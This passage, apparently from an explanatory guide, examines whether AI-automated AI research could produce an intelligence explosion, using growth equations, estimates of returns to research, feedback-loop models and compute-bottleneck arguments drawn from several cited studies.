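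Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations across 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A plausible reason is that readers who can't keep up fall back on works everyone already cites. If artificial researchers multiply the volume of AI research a hundredfold, the same thing could happen on a larger scale, and the field might produce enormous numbers of variations on the transformer.

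People inside the field have similar worries. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, told an audience at the TED AI conference that the flood of money and talent had narrowed research, according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*. He blamed investors who want returns and researchers who have to stand out in a crowd. In Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a paper that Narayanan co-wrote, the blame falls on benchmarks, the standard tests by which the field ranks its models. Biologists use the word "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one function and later becomes decisive for another. The paper argues that science advances in the same way, and that when a single rule decides which ideas survive, an idea that scores badly today has nowhere to wait until someone needs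 it. (Graphics processors are a fair example from AI's own history, since engineers built them for video games.)

Alexander agrees that conformity might one day hold AI research back, as it might hold back anything else, but adds that the research is going very fast by every available measure. That is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that herding has already stopped progress. Software efficiency has improved severalfold a year while the transformer has dominated, so researchers can crowd around one design and still make rapid gains by refining it. This does not show how long those gains will continue.

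It is hard to say whether artificial researchers would herd more or less than people. The causes Jones identifies are human ones, and a company could order a thousand copies to spend a month on an unfashionable idea with no careers at stake. Chu and Evans studied human readers, who have limited time, whereas an AI could read everything. But copies of a single model share the same biases, and a company that keeps whichever results score best on a benchmark is using the selection rule that Lotfi and colleagues warn about. The guide suggests that the AI community may be worse than other scientific communities at finding new paradigms. If so, artificial researchers trained on its papers could have the same weakness.

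### Gradual automation and steep growth

Alexander also expects AI to take over AI research gradually, but he compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

A steady rise in automation can produce a steep rise in research speed. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, that AI does its share in almost no time, and that people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does a fraction f of the work, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

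| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the automated share of research work rises by ten percentage points a year, the first year brings an 11% speed-up that few people outside the laboratories would notice, while the ninth year doubles the speed from five times the original to ten. This acceleration involves no discontinuity. The same formula also supports the sceptics' case, because if the last tenth of the work cannot be automated, research never goes more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. The judgement and creativity that Narayanan considers hard to verify are good candidates for that last tenth.

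So gradual automation alone does not imply that capability will rise slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also need automation to stop before it is complete, or to meet some other obstacle. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues for such a position. It accepts that self-improvement is real and that coding assistants are making much of AI research easier, but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly pulls far ahead of people.

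A gradual start would at least leave time to notice what was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how steeply research speeds up. In the table, the speed-up is only fivefold when a laboratory has automated 80% of its research, but reaches a hundredfold at 99%.

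### Ceilings near the human level

Capability might also stay limited because, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Narayanan's example in the keynote is the weather. Small disturbances grow in a chaotic system, so no intelligence will predict the exact weather a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this. If he is right, a superhuman AI researcher could keep improving AI systems and still find them hardly better than people at the things that matter most.

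Weather forecasting shows that limits exist, but it is poor evidence of where they are. Forecasters have become much better at predicting the coming week, even though they have no hope of predicting the weather a year ahead.

Researchers commonly grade forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p, given all the information that anyone could use, and the forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is

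p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. For an event with a true chance of 70%, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.22, and even a perfect forecaster would improve on that by less than 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe geopolitical forecasting has similarly little room for improvement.

Nobody observes p, so experts' scores alone cannot show how much room they have to improve. Suppose that experts give 80% to many events that look alike to them, and that 70% of the events happen. Their average score is 0.22. If no clues could have separated the events further, that score is close to the best possible. But if every expert overlooked clues that divided the events into some with a true chance of 95% and others with a true chance of 5%, the irreducible error was below 0.05, and the experts could have done much better. A forecaster who beats the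 best people by a wide margin would show that they were not at the ceiling, while a long series of failures to beat them would suggest that they were.

### The forecasting evidence

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, claims that the predictions about both forecasting and persuasion are already proving false. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI and human forecasters. According to the critique's figures, language models have overtaken the median member of the public and trail superforecasters by about 20%. A linear extrapolation puts the models level with superforecasters by mid-2027.

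This does not falsify the prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools. The median member of the public has no training, so superforecasters are a much better comparison, and on these figures they were still ahead. Even a tie in 2027 would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and if the models then stopped improving, it would be some of the best evidence yet for a ceiling. A clear and repeated win over teams of superforecasters on geopolitical questions would count against the prediction.

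The trend does count against the weaker claim that forecasting needs some human quality AI lacks. It also matters for the cost of forecasting, because an AI that only equalled the best forecasters could answer thousands of questions a day, even if its accuracy could improve no further.

### The persuasion evidence

On persuasion, *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. This doesn't directly test the original prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because someone who changes their mind in a debate gives up nothing. The critique also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases do involve terrible harm to the person persuaded, if persuasion is what happened, but they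 don't show whether a trained human would have been less persuasive.

The debates at least suggest that AI can argue more persuasively than many people. But this is compatible with the limit Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, which is near the performance of trained people.

Alexander objected in 2025 that someone who knew only their own village could not have predicted a speaker like Ronald Reagan, and that the most persuasive person observed so far is unlikely to mark the limit of what is possible. This is a good reason to doubt that today's most persuasive people are exactly at the limit, but it is not evidence that AI is more persuasive than they are.

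A closer test would compare AI with trained persuaders, such as professional fundraisers, when both ask people to make a real sacrifice. Even a donation might not qualify, because people who give to a cause they care about may be doing just what they want with their money. Since Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, they could fairly ask that the fundraisers get advice from an AI.

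Comparing AI with people who use AI has its own problems. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for years he maintained that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner stopped adding anything in about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards speed. *AI is not normal technology* counters with the example of protein structure prediction, reporting that human accuracy had plateaued at about 40% before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. Human performance can evidently plateau for a long time while much improvement is still possible.

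### What a ceiling would do to the loop

Limits on how well AI can forecast elections or persuade voters would have almost no effect on the loop, because an AI can write a better training algorithm without being able to predict an election. These limits matter for the argument's last premise, that other abilities will rise along with ability at AI research. They would make the systems a superhuman researcher builds less formidable in politics or business than some defenders of the argument expect.

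AI research does depend on forecasting which experiments will turn out better, and much of what people call research taste is skill at making these predictions. Nobody knows how much of the error in them can be removed. If most of it can, a superhuman researcher could skip the failures and reach the same results with far fewer experiments. Otherwise, even a brilliant AI researcher would have to run experiments to find out what works, and its progress would depend on how many its chips could run.

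## Whether AI research would speed up or run into diminishing returns

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed set of chips and never have to wait for an experiment. Their progress could still either speed up or slow down. Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, or smarter ones, but discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

Eth and Davidson (2025) give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling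 takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

In another version, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Ideas still get harder to find, but the first three doublings now take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

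### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency and R the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is

θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a staff of fixed size makes progress half as fast once A has doubled. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they get in each other's way or make the same discoveries.

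As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling A lets the chips run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to

A^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. Eth and Davidson describe r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In their toy example, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

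Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. For a given r, more duplicated effort (a lower λ) weakens the trend without changing its direction. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last.

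### Growth with no ceiling that still slows down

The next table follows three values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month.

| Total gain in software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| About 1,000 times | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| About 1 million times | 91 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |

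At r = 0.7, A grows without limit, rising in the long run roughly as time to the power 7/3. But its growth rate falls towards zero, so the growth isn't runaway, and the later rows of the table take a very long time to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but this doesn't commit them to any value of r. At r = 1.2, the equation makes A infinite after about nine months, which can't happen, so something the equation leaves out must slow the growth before then.

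The starting pace of progress matters as well as r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. A company that can train a leading model has enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. That speed-up would happen once, whatever the value of r, and it could be small at first. If the earliest artificial researchers needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

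It seems unlikely that r would be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it close to 1. During the COVID pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell, and they might do the same with AI research as progress speeds up or slows down.

### Estimates from human research

Researchers can already estimate r, because the equation also applies to human researchers. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort increases, the extra effort must be just offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, r would be about 1.6.

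Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made such estimates for several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson report its central figures:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson put most weight on computer vision, which they consider closest to the most advanced AI. The figure for that field has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either slow down or speed up. They conclude that the feedback would probably overcome diminishing returns.

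Two researchers connected with Epoch are more doubtful. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and found central estimates above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew by about 0.85 a year and computing power by about 1.3. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, makes the combined growth about 1.15. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, which is a threefold gain each year. The ratio is 0.96, just below the threshold. (It would be lower still if a shortage of experiment compute held back the artificial researchers.)

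Both measures of effort miss work from other fields and institutions. Language models rely on residual connections, a network design feature that owes much to computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research behind these models. Counting only OpenAI's staff misses the academic work its researchers read. Ho and Whitfill suspect that r would rise if the figures included universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at the companies.

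The measures of output are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant, although progress may have sped up with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Most of the estimates also concern the cost of training a model, but the number of artificial researchers depends on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson think the two costs have fallen at roughly similar rates.

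Better data would not settle whether the equation suits AI research. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation might multiply research labour many times within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of software limits how much extra labour can achieve at any moment, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

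The equation also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. Even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay coherent, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. The true returns are higher than the estimates if a small gain in ability is worth many extra copies, but lower if ability has risen much more slowly than efficiency.

This evidence supports neither Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow nor a confident prediction that diminishing returns will stop the loop. The central estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, and their likely errors are larger than their distances from it.

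### A test of today's loop

People still do much of AI research, so doubling software efficiency today less than doubles total research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when a feedback loop that includes both people and AI would sustain itself. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and most of his eight co-authors are at universities. They think people use "recursive self-improvement" in too many ways, so they ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed.

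They draw AI development as a diagram of arrows. One arrow runs from software efficiency to AI capability, and another runs back from capability to the rate at which software improves. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the two strengths gives the strength of the loop. A further arrow runs directly from efficiency to its own rate of improvement, and becomes weaker as ideas get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if

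direct effect + loop effect > 1

This agrees with the growth equation. The direct effect is 1 − β, and under full automation on fixed hardware the loop effect is λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when r does. For today's mixed research, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

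They set r at 1 because software efficiency, the staff of AI companies and the supply of computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A model's score has typically risen by about 6.5 points when training compute rose by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. With these figures, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

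Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI, a gain of about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a speed-up of roughly ten times.

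Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is based on what engineers said in a survey. Labour is also only one part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' speed does. Both points suggest the loop was weaker than 0.56 over this period.

Other uncertainties could put it above the threshold. The 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the last eight would account for the rest of the fourfold gain, at about 16% a point. The latest models would then have met the threshold, even though the average is below it.

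The threshold depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain each year, but they also list a recent estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster but software is not improving faster, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

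Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The claim that the loops are strengthening is more secure because it depends only on the trend in how much AI helps, while a single better measurement could change the conclusion that they are still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

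Their result also doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. A loop that is too weak while people do much of the work might become strong enough once AI does all of it.

### Acceleration that runs out

A loop can pass the test at first and fail it later, because the strengths of the arrows change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", since AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than others. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The run still needs just over half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. The spurt then ends unless AI starts improving the other process too.

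Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. If the kernels that run a model on its chips already achieve 50% of the best possible efficiency, no researcher can more than double their efficiency. An AI system could improve kernels rapidly for a few months and mislead its developers into expecting that pace to continue.

METR has seen returns fall within a single task. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train faster. Human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a short person picking apples, who quickly strips the low branches and gains little from more time under the tree. The result comes from a single run and shows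 how quickly one generation of AI used up its ideas, whereas a self-sustaining loop would rely on each new generation finding improvements that the previous one could not.

Acceleration might also stay within a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capability that improves algorithms from the "broad" capability that matters to the economy, and acceleration requires only the narrow kind to feed back into research. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in software, mathematics and games, and slower progress where results are hard to check. Narrow acceleration would satisfy the first five premises of the defenders' argument but leave in doubt the sixth, that other abilities rise along with research ability.

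### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in the same month, describes the loop by a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists describe a disease by the number of people each patient infects. An improvement in AI's research ability leads to further improvements, and their effects grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1. The formula is

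χ · a / σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The denominator σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev measures ability by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. If that cost falls at the same rate as software efficiency rises, and no gains are lost (χ = 1), then a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number equals r.

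Burtsev adds a delay between an improvement and the arrival of a successor that benefits from it. If the reproduction number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many researchers the company employs. The delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, as it does in the simple equation, because nobody can benefit from a successor before it exists.

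The model also treats the speed of progress separately from the strength of the loop. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A field could therefore advance very quickly with a weak loop, or cross the threshold and still progress at an ordinary pace for a while. This means a steep rise in benchmark scores is not enough to tell whether a field has crossed the threshold.

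Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory's reproduction number is only 0.6 on its own, but the pair's is 1.1, so improvements multiply. An estimate based on a single company, such as the one for Anthropic, could therefore miss a feedback loop across the whole field.

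In Burtsev's simulations, σ rises without limit as AI approaches the most that a given research approach can achieve, so every period of self-amplification comes to an end. The simulations differ only in the value of a. (The time scale starts from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and the level at which AGI turns into superintelligence is arbitrary.)

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
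|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (never self-amplifying) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 (briefly self-amplifying) | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour, and no data support one row over another. In the third row's simulation, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI arrives. That brief rise still brings everything after it forward, and the later step to superintelligence takes about 12 years instead of the 72 it would take without feedback.

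### How large a jump would be enough

No feedback loop can continue forever on fixed hardware. A chip performs a limited number of operations each second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so software efficiency has a maximum. As research approaches that maximum, r must fall below 1. Eth and Davidson accept this and say that nobody knows how far the first fully automated researchers would be from the limit.

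In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to guess how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain by asking various people and having others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors called these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range may also put more probability on disappointing ones.

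If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency equals three years of ordinary progress. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and λ is 1, that gain takes about six months at r = 1.2 and ten months at r = 1. Even at r = 0.95, where each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, it takes just under twelve months. At r = 0.7, efficiency rises about 46-fold in the first year, which equals a little over a year and a half of ordinary progress.

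Compressing ten years of progress into one would require software efficiency to rise ten-billionfold on the same chips. With r at 1.2, the equation allows this within about nine months, so whether it could happen would depend on how far software can improve. If software could improve only eightfold before reaching its maximum, a runaway loop with r = 1.2 would finish in under three months and yield less than one year of ordinary progress.

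The defenders' conclusion therefore requires only a finite improvement, from AI that matches people at research to AI that greatly exceeds them, not runaway growth in the strict sense. A large jump that produced years of progress in months would count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, even if progress then levelled off. Showing that r is below 1, or that a limit exists, doesn't rule out such a jump. Sceptics would have to show that the limit is close, that r is well below 1, or that automated research would start slowly.

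## Whether research skill can replace experiments and computing power

The growth equation described artificial researchers who never had to wait for an experiment. In practice, nobody can work out on paper whether a change to a large neural network will improve it. Researchers train one model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. Many changes help by only a few percent, and a difference that small can be due to chance, so researchers repeat the runs. They also have to check that the change still helps when combined with other changes and when used in larger models.

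Experiments take a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs behind its products, and the other 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of language models, give similar ratios.

Sceptics worry that if a company multiplied its AI researchers a thousandfold, they would all have to wait for the same chips to run experiments. Moving chips from the AI researchers to experiments would not help for long, since a company that already uses half its chips for experiments can at most double that share. Defenders answer that better researchers would learn more from each experiment and skip the pointless ones. The two sides disagree about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which measures how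 easily one can replace the other.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often combine two inputs with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, all set to 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much labour matters today compared with compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ).

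If ρ is above 0, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At exactly 0, the formula becomes L^α·K^(1−α), known as Cobb–Douglas. The pace then has no ceiling, but adding labour alone raises it less than proportionally.

If α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, increasing labour from 1 to 100 makes progress about six times as fast. L^ρ falls to about 0.40, its average with 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^−5 is about 6. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times the original.

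| Research labour | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 5.3 | 15 | 36 | 100 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |

The ceiling also depends heavily on α. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the ceiling is only 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and 2.25 at ρ = −0.5.

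If the pace of research has a ceiling, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With returns to research of 1.2 and no duplicated effort, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency makes the same research effort about 316 times less productive. Even with the maximum 32-fold speedup, progress would then run at about a tenth of today's pace.

### Epoch's case and Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with Eth, regards the shortage of compute as the best objection to a software-only intelligence explosion. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the objection and quotes Epoch AI's version of it. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but noted that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. Its example was US manufacturing, where a 2014 study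 put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch judged this low enough for an explosion to fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson was not sure how Epoch had reached the tenfold figure, but the growth equation gives a similar one. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling on research effort is 5.7 times today's level. If r is 1.2, then by the time efficiency has risen eightfold, the added difficulty of finding ideas cancels that gain. After that, progress would be slower than it is today, even with unlimited labour. At ρ = −0.2, efficiency would have to rise 64-fold to reach the same point.

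Davidson gives several reasons not to apply figures from manufacturing to AI research. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and ρ is hard to estimate accurately. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient.

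Most of the estimates also cover short periods. If a factory doubles its workforce and keeps the same machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers can later reorganise production around them. Charles Jones has suggested that this is why labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other over the long run, where ρ is close to 0. Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might reorganise AI research within days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new way of working is better, and that could take experiments too.

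He also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AIs do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. This would not help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because its artificial researchers run on those chips and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than the chips could directly.

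A more practical reply is that AI researchers could become cleverer and faster, whereas the manufacturing studies measured what happens when a firm hires more workers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. To get the same gain from extra researchers of ordinary skill, the company would need about 100 times as many at ρ = −0.2, and at ρ = −0.5 no number would be enough. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but most people who have worked in research would probably accept that one well-chosen experiment can make many bad ones unnecessary.

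Davidson then uses the formula to argue against Epoch. A ρ of −0.4 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, would speed up progress less than sixfold. He finds any ceiling on the speed-up below 10 implausible and has some doubts about one below 30. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and improve every part of the software, options with no good equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on his judgement of what superhuman researchers could do, which he formed partly by talking to human researchers, and he allows that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

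His remaining argument is that the formula assumes the most constrained part of research limits overall progress. There may be several ways to improve AI, some of which need few large experiments. Developers can write better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), or have models generate training data for their successors. If one of these methods works, researchers can use it even if the others are blocked. But that method has to produce enough progress by itself, and improvements of a single kind often run out.

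Davidson is close to the middle. He expects limited compute to do little to slow progress in the early stages, but thinks it could well stop an explosion after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, raised a historical objection to the formula. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while human labour at the frontier had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on ever cheaper chips.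 The commenter thought this prediction was very false. Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple formula. Another reply pointed out that the relative price of compute had also fallen by orders of magnitude, so what matters is how strongly companies responded to the change in price.

### What four laboratories bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that response. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

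Their method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, the company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals how easily it can replace one with the other:

log(compute per employee) = elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu first measured research compute directly, as a number of computations, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. In the formula, with equal weights, a hundred times the labour would make progress about 35 times as fast, and adding more labour would keep speeding it up without a ceiling.

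Raw compute may be a poor measure of how many useful experiments a laboratory can run, because experiments close to the size of the best model need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, defined as research compute divided by training compute. They did this by adding training compute to the equation as a control. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

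The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same purchases because they use different prices. One uses the price of computation, which fell greatly relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they must be using it in place of something else. The other uses the price of frontier-scale experiments, which rose even relative to wages because the models grew so fast. Since companies spent a larger share even as this price rose, they probably cannot do without these experiments.

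Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has somewhat better data. But adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This favours the second version, although both could be wrong.

Their weakest figure is for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier-scale experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The algebra supports the warning. With a fixed ratio, once the equation controls for training compute, research compute per employee can vary only with the number of employees. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes from changes in headcount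 and contains no independent information about experiments.

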